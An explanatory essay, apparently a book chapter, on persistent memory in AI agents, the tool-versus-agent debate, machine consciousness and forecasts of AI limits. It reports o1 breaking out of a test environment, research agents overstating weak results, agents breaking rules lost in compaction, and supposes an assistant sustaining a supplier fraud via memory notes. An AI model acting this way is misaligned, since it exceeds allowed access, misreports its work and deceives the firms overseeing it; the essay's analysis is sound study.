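In June 2025 Charles Packer, who runs the start-up Letta, described a common complaint about language models. A user tells a model that she is allergic to peanuts, then starts a new conversation and asks for recipes, and the model has no record of the allergy. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google AI’s Jeff Dean and Hugging Face’s CEO are backing*, quotes him as saying that models can't remember "other than just putting more and more into the context window". Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with agents that work on one project for days. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem* quotes them as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

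A system without persistent memory couldn't maintain the accountant's cover story from one month to the next. Persistent memory is information outside the weights that a system can write in one session and read in another.

### The model and the system around it

A model's probabilities for the next token depend only on its weights and its context. A long conversation with the model on Monday therefore makes no difference to its probabilities on Tuesday if the weights and Tuesday's context are the same as they would have been without it.

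The system described earlier emailed the purchasing department because Harlow Paper wasn't in the supplier database. If the department replies that the company is genuine, the system pays. When another Harlow invoice arrives the next month, the search again finds no match, and the system sends the department the same question. Even a forgetful clerk might find the name familiar, but the model retains no trace of it. The objection is therefore right about a model by itself, as long as its weights stay fixed.

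A scaffold can get around this by keeping a store, S, which it updates after each session and consults before the next one:

Sₜ₊₁ = write(Sₜ, session *t*)

cₜ₊₁ = instructions + select(Sₜ₊₁, request) + request

The model still computes f(θ, c) and retains nothing, but the context now depends on the store, which depends on what happened earlier. If the scaffold saves the line "Purchasing confirmed Harlow Paper on 3 March" and adds it to the context in April, the system can pay the second invoice without asking. The system then has a memory even though the model does not. Letta describes designing an agent's memory as deciding which tokens enter the context window.

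Packer's complaint made an exception for text put into the context, and memory systems work by putting text there. He and his colleagues had already built an early one, MemGPT, which they published in 2023. It borrows an idea from ordinary computers. A computer has a small, fast working memory and a large, slow disk, and its operating system moves data between them so that programs seem to have more working memory than they do. In MemGPT, the context serves as the working memory and an external store as the disk, and the model itself controls what moves between them.

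Systems need such a method because they can't keep everything in the context. In August 2025 Anthropic raised the limit for one of its models to a million tokens, enough for more than 75,000 lines of code, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Google and Anthropic Are Fixing AI's Biggest Flaw*. One software company's internal documents, which Anthropic later used in an experiment, came to about 420 million tokens. A system working with those documents has to choose which small part of them the model sees.

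### How a memory system works

Either the scaffold or the model decides what to save to memory. In *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, the scaffold follows a fixed rule. After each task, it saves summaries of the problem, the solution and the reasoning, along with the tools the agent used and whether it succeeded. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model decides what to save, and it can create, read, change and delete files in its own folder.

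The store can be a set of ordinary files, like that folder, or a database of vectors, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes from pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Files are easier for people to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a file creates a permanent version, so a firm can see what an agent wrote and restore an earlier state.

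Choosing the entries is harder than saving them. In a vector database, the scaffold turns the new request into a vector too, measures how close each stored vector is to it, and takes the closest few. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the request to pay a Harlow Paper invoice has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the store holds three notes:

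| Note | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing confirmed Harlow Paper on 3 March | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Paper and toner go on the stationery budget | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Never split a payment to avoid the second signature | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

A scaffold that takes the two closest notes leaves out the rule about signatures, because the rule applies to every payment but doesn't closely resemble any one of them. Similarity search works well for facts about Harlow Paper but poorly for general rules. When the memory is stored in files, the model typically reads a short description of the store and opens whatever looks relevant, so the files need sensible names. Systems also retrieve information the user doesn't need. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude for ending an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question relates to the user's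 job search.

The scaffold then adds the chosen entries to the context, often before the new request and up to a length limit. The model processes them like any other text, with no separate channel for memories, so a false note can influence its output as much as a true one.

Memory stores grow, so some process has to condense them. Within one long session, many systems use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the scaffold replaces it with the summary. Between sessions, Anthropic offers a process called "dreaming". The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes it as a background job that reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store, leaving the old one intact. The name refers to the way sleep seems to help people consolidate memories. In *Claude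 tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, Thomas points out that "dreaming" here means checking and reorganising files, and doesn't imply that the model sleeps or has experiences.

### When products began to remember

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on all of a user's past conversations. Packer's peanut example, given two months later, was right about models but out of date about ChatGPT, the best-known product built on one. In August 2025 Google let Gemini learn from earlier chats by default, while Anthropic let some paying customers ask Claude to search their past chats, as Harvey describes. By the summer of 2026 Claude's memory was on by default for free and paying individual users, and the chatbot shared it with Cowork, an agent that operates a computer, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork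 sessions*.

Developers who build their own agents got similar tools. Anthropic announced its memory tool on 29 September 2025. *Building agents for financial services* describes the tool's folder of files, which sits on the developer's own infrastructure and persists across conversations. In April 2026 the company launched Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies, and soon added built-in memory as a public beta, as Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reports. Dreaming arrived on 6 May (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

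By October 2026 the largest companies were selling agents that keep working after the user closes the window. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and retains context across projects. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares Dots with Meta's Muse, which can use details about a user in later tasks, and Google's Gemini Spark, which can keep a spreadsheet or calendar up to date on standing instructions. An agent with its own computer has persistent storage even if nobody designed a memory for it, because the files it saves are still there the next day.

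These changes have not given every AI system persistent memory. A firm can still send each invoice to a model through an interface with no memory store, and the objection is then as true as it was in 2022.

### How well stored notes work

Companies that sell AI memory report large benefits. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the online retailer Rakuten claims 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, claims a 30% gain in speed. Anthropic chose these customers and doesn't describe what they compared, so the figures show little about a typical user.

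Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, distinguishes logs of past sessions, notes, organised collections such as a wiki, and the text that finally enters the context. It reused the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. If the highest possible score is 1, memory gave each model about 53% of the possible improvement. The best systems in the benchmark's original tests achieved about a quarter, but that was an average over six subjects, some of them much less suited to note-taking than a database.

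The study also compared how two models took notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player earns badges by beating the leaders of a series of gyms. Each model had a folder for its notes and about 10,000 steps. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the results:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
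|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters | nearly a million | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. The game kept changing, so these notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 mostly wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which the screen would not show again. It didn't record its money or position, since it could read those off the screen at any time.

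The blogger qingze describes an earlier comparison by Anthropic with a similar result. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the game's second town, while Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. These comparisons can't show how much the notes contributed, because a better model would presumably win more badges even with equally good notes. The newer comparison also rests on a single game per model, as Thomas notes.

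Another part of the study changed only the notes. In the game, a cave system called Mt. Moon lies between two towns, with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude had written that a building near the entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never got through. The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude reached the next town in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single pair of runs, but it shows how a wrong note can make a system repeat an error, and why a system should keep its logs as well as its notes.

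The 420 million tokens of documents came from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással" kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that Claude turned about 350,000 of these documents into a wiki over 128 sessions. On a set of 25 questions, the score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after all 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised the score from 54% to 61%. On questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, the wiki scored 87%, against 73% for search alone. Lorica (2026) warns in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that organising documents this way costs money and that the result can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

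### A test with returning puzzles

A model may score higher with memory for many reasons, including that it already half knew some of the facts. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tried to rule out most of these reasons in *Continual-ARC* by using ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Solving them takes no special knowledge, only the ability to work out the rule from a few examples.

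The system faces a series of 200 puzzles built from 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid, so the system can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The appearances come in bursts of about three, typically separated by about thirty puzzles. On each puzzle, every wrong answer and every example the system requests adds one penalty point, up to eight points for each type. A puzzle it never solves gets all 16. If it asks for three examples, gives one wrong answer and then gets it right, it gets 4 points, or 25% of the maximum.

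After the series, Lenton and colleagues froze each system and gave it 100 new grids that used the familiar rules and 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. To measure what memory was worth, they compared its costs with those of the same system when they wiped its memory before every puzzle:

saving = (cost with wiped memory − cost with memory) / cost with wiped memory

A system that pays 8 points per puzzle with a wiped memory and 6 with its notes has saved 25%. With a model called GLM-5.3 Flash, the results were:

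| What the system keeps | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent chooses to write | 12% | 0% |
| Examples it has paid for, which the scaffold replays free of charge | 44% | −2% |
| A program for each rule, on expert instructions to the agent | 74% | 7% |
| A program for each rule, which the scaffold saves and runs | 81% | 5% |

The agent that chose its own notes saved 12%, much less than a scaffold that only replayed old examples. That 12% may not be a real saving, because the margin of error includes zero. The same agent saved 74% when its instructions told it to write, check and store one program per rule, so it could use a memory well but didn't do so unprompted. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, saved only 3% even with those instructions, which is also too little to distinguish from zero.

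Lenton and colleagues also tried a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, with three widely used scaffolds. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) discusses those results. One scaffold, hermes-agent, loaded saved notes nearly all of the 175 times a rule returned, but the notes held general advice that didn't reduce the cost. In another, prime-agent, the store for keeping notes between sessions was never created in 600 sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep a working program for each rule, the scaffolds saved between 17% and 62% of what a perfect memory could have saved.

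A stored note helps only if it reaches the model when it's needed. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose which six entries to give the model before it had seen the puzzle. The right rule reached the model only 40 of the 154 times it was available.

No system in the table saved a clear amount on new rules. The notes recorded how to do particular jobs and gave no measurable help with others. Training the weights worked better, and Qwen3.5-9B saved 29% on new rules after it learned to imitate the stronger model's moves.

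Other research suggests that notes from one kind of work can even hurt agents' performance in another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code over 12 rounds, with the same families of task recurring. Agents averaged 0.713 with one common set of instructions and 0.816 with only the instructions from the family they were working on. In a larger test over 27 randomly ordered series, separate memories beat the common memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055, so the common memory did slightly worse than the one that was never updated.

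Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue in *AGENTCL* (2026) that most earlier tests missed this sort of problem because they mainly checked whether a system could find facts in a long conversation. Their benchmark arranges tasks in controlled sequences, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists coding, research and language reasoning among the benchmark's subjects. A good agent has to reuse and combine what it learned earlier without interference from experience that doesn't apply.

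How well an AI agent uses memory depends on the model, the scaffold and the memory store. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with three scaffolds and several memory systems, and found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. Lorica adds that stronger models often managed their notes better with broad goals than with detailed rules, while more explicit instructions raised an older model's score in one experiment from 0.364 to 0.641. A report that "AI agents use memory badly" may therefore go out of date with a new model or better instructions.

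### Rules that disappear from summaries

A firm usually gives an agent its rules at the start of a session, and compaction can remove them when it summarizes the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this with seven models in 1,323 trials. With the rules in the context, no model broke them. After a single summary, the models broke them in 30% of trials, and two did so in 59%.

The researchers tested whether the summaries caused the failures. They had another model read a set of summaries, including some from trials in which an attacker had tried to influence the summariser. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary left it out. A model called GLM followed the rule in a long context without any summary, so length alone didn't explain the failures. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when the researchers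 gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when they put the rule back.

Losing a rule in compaction matters less if training has already built it into the weights. Breaches of general safety norms, which models tend to refuse anyway, rose by only 6 percentage points after compaction, while breaches of rules particular to an organisation rose from 0% to 50%. For example, a model would have little reason to follow a ban on splitting payments to avoid a second signature if nobody had mentioned it.

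Real sessions show a milder version of the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions between users and agents and listed the 269 requirements that users had stated before a summary. About 81% survived, or 75.5% when a different model judged. Instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The paper points out that an agent can recover what to build from its own half-finished work, but the work contains no trace of an instruction like "don't contact the client". In a separate test with three standing rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80% of its summaries, although it was prompted to keep the user's constraints.

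Developers can prevent much of this with little effort by having the scaffold add the rules to every context, instead of relying on the summary to include them. A technology consultant writing in Mint recommends keeping an agent's mandate outside its memory, so that the mandate takes precedence when the two conflict. He also worries about a slower change. For example, a client mentions a tight budget once, and the agent later treats choosing the cheapest supplier as a standing instruction. The agent then no longer works as it did when the firm approved it, even though no one has changed the rules.

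### Whether notes count as memory

Some critics accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to memory. When Anthropic described how its agents leave progress notes for the next session, *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, mocked the company for presenting a notepad as something more sophisticated. The description is fair, but whether it matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from comparing AI with people.

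An AI system could pursue a harmful plan over several weeks and many sessions with only a written record of the plan, a way to find the record at the right moment, and a model that acts on it. A person could do the same with a diary. An accountant's fraud would still be fraud in court if she kept her list of invented suppliers in a notebook instead of in her head.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the brain. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the address is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking.

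The systems described above meet these conditions unevenly. Claude's wrong note about Mt. Moon shows that a system can rely on its notes as Otto does, even when they are wrong. But a system that receives the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions is more like an Otto who usually leaves his notebook at home. On this view, whether a stored note counts as part of a system's memory depends partly on how reliably the scaffold delivers it, which engineers can measure and improve.

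Notes don't necessarily give a system skill. Patel's saxophone student could read every earlier student's notes and still be unable to play. The puzzle results fit his point, since notes helped with familiar rules but gave no clear help with new ones. Retrieval alone therefore doesn't support the prediction that an AI system will steadily get better at its job as an employee does.

Claims about identity and experience may need more still. John Locke held that someone is the same person who did something years ago because she can remember doing it from the inside. Reading in a diary that you went to the dentist in March is not remembering the visit, even if the diary is accurate and in your handwriting. An AI session that reads notes from an earlier one learns what happened in it, but that doesn't show that anything experienced the earlier session or that the later one is the same subject.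 Several agents can also read one store at the same time, which makes it harder to say whose memory it is. So the existence of the store isn't enough to show that deleting the notes would wrong the system, as destroying a person's memories would wrong her. The evidence in this section concerns what systems can retrieve and use, and it doesn't settle whether it would.

The employee table's row on remembering last month now describes a similarity between the firm's dishonest accountant and any AI system with a working memory store. An assistant could record in March that it had registered a false supplier and find the record in April, provided that it wrote down the useful details and the scaffold returned them. It might also break the firm's rule on second signatures without any dishonest aim, because a summary had left the rule out, whereas the accountant knows which rule she is breaking.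 The firm can read the assistant's notes, see when each one changed and restore an earlier version, which it cannot do with the accountant's memory. That helps only if somebody looks and the notes plainly describe what the assistant is doing.

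## Which differences disappear and which last

In 2022 an AI system differed from the firm's accountant in what it could remember from one month to the next and what it could learn on the job. By late 2026 programmers had mostly removed the difference in memory, since any programmer could write software that saved a file between sessions, and customers wanted it. Most deployed models still learned far less from their work than she did, because nobody had a reliable way to add knowledge to a model's weights without damaging what was already there.

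### What holds a difference in place

| What holds it in place | What would end it | How predictable the end is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineering limit that people are working on | a method that works outside the laboratory | fairly, if there is a measured trend; poorly, if it needs a new idea | models do worse than people at visual reasoning |
| A limit that buyers pay to have removed | a product good enough to sell | the direction is predictable, the date much less so | AI gives advice but doesn't act on it |
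| A choice by developers, users or regulators | a different choice | poorly, since it can end overnight | a person has to approve every payment |
| Digital hardware | a move to hardware whose contents nobody can copy | very, since nobody needs to do anything for the difference to last | anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them |
| A definition or value judgement | a change in what people mean or accept | not at all from progress in AI | only living things can be conscious |

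Some engineering limits are much easier to forecast than others. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimate how soon a limit will end from the size of the advance it needs. From smallest to largest, the advances are ordinary incremental work, a breakthrough like the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and a change on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to be enough for visual reasoning. On part of a test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott say large gains there wouldn't surprise them, but they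 had no trend to extrapolate from.

When a difference persists because of a choice, research trends are a poor guide to whether it will last. A firm that requires a clerk to approve every payment could drop the rule at any time without any change in the technology. The cost of the clerk and the insurer's requirements are better guides to whether the firm will keep it.

Differences that come from digital hardware are the safest to rely on. A person's skills depend on the physical structure of her brain, which nobody can reproduce in another head, whereas an AI's weights are numbers that any digital computer can store. Engineers could end copying by building AI on chips that each learn around their own physical quirks, because the weights from one chip would then be useless on another. But developers have little reason to build such chips, since they gain a great deal from copying.

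One difference can have several causes. Developers freeze a model's weights to prevent forgetting, save money, and keep their safety tests valid, so solving forgetting alone wouldn't make every assistant learn on the job.

### Tools and agents

The debate over the difference between tools and agents, which began long before language models became useful, was a test of whether demand from buyers can end a difference. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that feared advanced AI would pursue goals harmful to people. One of his complaints, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected this distinction. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes much better than he does but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

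*Tools versus agents*, an online post about the critique, quotes his definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then reports that action to the user in a readable form, with the likely intermediate outcomes and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who read both plans would reject the first.

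Karnofsky thought people could easily set up any existing AI as a tool. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which he understood as AIs with goals of their own that people confine and question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, classed the proposed systems as oracles in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, writing that he would call them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

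In our firm, a tool would print a list of invoices it recommended paying, and a clerk would approve them. An agent would do the same calculation but pay the invoices itself. One reader of Karnofsky's critique made fun of this distinction with a mock program that worked out how to achieve peace on earth and then asked the user to press Enter.

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people wouldn't keep humans approving an AI's decisions for long, because AIs that act on their own would be worth more. Suppose a system checks an invoice in five seconds and a clerk needs two minutes to approve it. The firm can pay 30 invoices an hour with the clerk and 720 without her, and a faster model would raise only the second number.

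Branwen also expected agents to be better at answering questions. A system that can choose what to read next, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database should do better than one limited to the input it receives. Since these choices are actions, a developer who trains a system to make them well is training an agent, even if the system only produces answers. Branwen added that a system that only answers questions could still do harm, because it can improve its answers by making the world easier to predict. For example, an assistant that the firm rewards for accurate forecasts of payment dates could do well by advising every department to pay on the last possible day.

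Branwen was right about the market. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own. By late 2026 the largest companies were selling agents such as OpenAI's Dots. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute this to business sense and user demand in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

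They also make the stronger claim that developers can't keep their systems as docile tools just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence that a model can remove obstacles nobody asked it to remove, but o1 could do so only because it had access to a computer. When the same model answers questions in a chat window without tools, a person has to carry out whatever it suggests.

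Branwen's claim that agents learn better is harder to judge. In a later online debate, another participant accepted that people would build agents, but argued that most of the intelligence would come from very large models trained to predict a fixed collection of data, because such training uses computation so efficiently. Developers have combined the two approaches by starting agentic training from a model that has already learned to predict text.

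In 2016, people could foresee from the market that AI systems would move from giving advice to acting, but they couldn't predict when, because early language-model agents kept failing on long tasks. "AI only gives advice" is still true of any system whose owner has a clerk handle the last step.

### An AI designed not to act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues for keeping the difference on purpose. It warns that people could lose control of highly capable agents, and proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and leaves a person to take it, whereas Scientist AI is not meant to look for the best action at all. One part of it, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions using many theories, each weighted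 by its probability.

Suppose the firm asks whether it would lose money by paying an unfamiliar supplier, and two theories fit its records. There is a 70% probability that the supplier is genuine and somebody forgot to register it, in which case the chance of a loss is 1%. There is a 30% probability that somebody invented the supplier, in which case the chance of a loss is 95%. The overall chance of a loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 29%. A system that considered only the more probable theory would answer 1%.

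Bengio and his co-authors suggest using these estimates as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a limit of 5%, it would block this payment, and the firm could ask a person to look into the supplier.

This would be useful, and it means that Scientist AI can succeed without replacing agents. Its lack of agency is still vulnerable, however, because anyone with a system that accurately predicts consequences can ask it which of ten actions is most likely to produce some result, take that action, and ask again. The design may keep the system from acquiring aims in training, but a user can still supply one. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the approach. A non-profit is under less pressure to sell agents, but its competitors are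 under as much as before. Whether such a system stays non-agentic therefore depends heavily on who controls it and what the law allows.

### Objections to machine consciousness

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts objections to the idea that language models are conscious by how long he expects them to last. The paper began as a talk in November 2022, a few months after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's language models was sentient. Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, which most people think a bat has and a water bottle doesn't.

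Chalmers asks anyone who denies that language models are conscious to name a feature X that the models lack, and to give reasons for thinking that a system without X probably isn't conscious. Objectors often treat these as one claim. The first, that models lack X, describes a difference between the columns of a table like Hesse's, and developers may be able to remove that difference. The second, that consciousness requires X, describes a vertical relation, which a new model can't change, although a better theory of consciousness might.

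| X | Why the language models of 2022 seemed to lack it | How developers might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | they run on silicon chips | they can't, while they use silicon |
| Senses and a body | they only handled text | models that process images and control real or virtual bodies |
| Models of the world and of oneself | they contradicted themselves and described their own processing badly | more training may be enough, since a good model of the world helps with prediction |
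| Recurrent processing (feedback loops that keep an internal state) | information passed through them almost entirely in one direction | network designs with feedback, which were common a few years earlier |
| A global workspace (a central store that shares information among many separate processes) | standard models had no such store | systems that connect text, image and sound through a small shared space |
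| Unified agency | one model can play many characters | a model trained to be one person or one animal |

Chalmers thought all of these objections were temporary, except perhaps the one from biology. In most cases, someone had already built at least a simple system with the missing feature. For instance, Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and found evidence that it kept track of all 64 squares.

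Chalmers thought it reasonable to give each feature at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness. If the six features were independent, a system that lacked them all would have at most a (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, chance of being conscious. The features aren't independent, which raises the figure, but there may also be requirements nobody has listed, which would lower it. He settled on "somewhere under 10 percent" for the models of the time. He also thought it reasonable to put the chance of having sophisticated systems with all the features except biology within a decade at over 50%, and the chance that such systems would be conscious at 50% or more. Together these give at least 25%. He warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

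By the same arithmetic, such a case against consciousness weakens as developers add the missing features. Each addition removes a factor of 2/3, so the 9% probability of consciousness rises to 13% after one, 20% after two, and 67% after five, when only biology is missing. Chalmers's own estimate for that last case starts at 50%, which leaves some room for unlisted requirements.

In July 2023 he added an afterword. GPT-4 had come out since the talk, and he saw clear advances in conversation, handling images and building agents. He didn't think these changed his analysis, but progress had been faster than he expected, so he wrote that his predictions "might even be somewhat conservative".

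People can still disagree about whether developers have supplied a feature. Chalmers asks for "genuine memory" of the kind consciousness requires. A file of notes that software adds to the context is enough to keep a cover story straight, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on feedback inside the network could reasonably reply that a file isn't the kind of memory consciousness requires. Without an agreed test for genuine memory, it is unclear when the objection that AI systems lack it would expire.

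The objection from biology is different because its soundness does not depend on how advanced AI systems become. Chalmers himself rejects it and thinks that what matters is how the parts of a system are connected, whatever they are made of. His colleague Ned Block holds that consciousness needs a kind of electrochemical processing that silicon lacks. If so, no improvement to a silicon system would make it conscious. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, 27% rejected it or leaned against it, and 29% were neutral.

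### How earlier lists of limits have fared

Researchers keep publishing lists of what AI can't do, so we can check some forecasts of this sort against what happened. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report for which it had assembled a panel of 24 researchers and surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. AAAI (2025) said that nothing guaranteed that language models reasoned correctly, and that the best models of December 2024 had correctly answered less than half of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other limits from the report, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and understanding of the physical world. Khoja and Hiscott's October 2025 essay scores models on ten abilities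 that well-educated adults have. It gives GPT-4, from 2023, 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes continual learning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts for a similar list, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, and asked what evidence would show progress on each limit. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. AISI suggested that one sign of progress would be top journals accepting papers written by AI.

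In 2025 ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by the AI system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such an acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one success.

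Kirgis and his co-authors tried a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as a conference reviewer would.

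The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

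Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had argued earlier that AI is a normal technology, so the result suits their views. But they released most of the evidence for others to judge, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures. The results cover only AI research and may not apply to fields such as mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. Newer models have since come out.

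The result suggests that a dishonest assistant at the firm could register the supplier, write the invoices and schedule the payments, but might carry on with the scheme long after the accountant would have noticed that the auditor was suspicious.

The other limits have changed by very different amounts:

| Limit | Who listed it | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual logic puzzles | Khoja and Hiscott | almost gone on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, where the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
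| Memory of past sessions | AAAI, Khoja and Hiscott | gone wherever a product keeps a store, but saved notes gave no clear help with new puzzles in the tests by Lenton and colleagues |
| Long tasks and planning | AAAI, AISI | much smaller; Faisal relays that recent models finish tasks of about a working week |
| Continual learning | AAAI, AISI, Khoja and Hiscott | smaller; Cursor updates its model's weights from use, but the systems Asawa and colleagues tested gained only modestly from experience |
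| Reliability | AISI | smaller, but by Naam's figures systems are far less reliable on employees' own tasks than METR's chart suggests |
| Factual accuracy | AAAI, Khoja and Hiscott | in October 2025 GPT-5 still gave false answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, and Claude models to far fewer |
| Understanding of the physical world | AAAI, Khoja and Hiscott | close to chance on IntPhys 2 in October 2025 |
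| Open-ended research | AISI | still there in August 2026, for the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set |

Khoja and Hiscott were right about visual puzzles and continual learning. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap they discussed except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough. A year later, models had nearly mastered the visual puzzles, and continual learning was still a problem. But Khoja and Hiscott had treated memory of past sessions as part of the same problem, and keeping notes between sessions took no breakthrough. The factual accuracy row is harder to interpret because a model can decline to answer, so its shares of right and wrong answers needn't add up to 100%. SimpleQA also doesn't allow internet access, so a model with a search tool may do better.

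AISI's forecast for long tasks was too slow. At the time, the time horizon METR measures was doubling about every seven months, and AISI extrapolated to month-long tasks, at a 50% success rate, by 2030. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from a week to a month takes two doublings. If recent models can manage a working week and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal relays, they would reach a month in about seven months, around the middle of 2027. This assumes the working-week figure also uses a 50% success rate.

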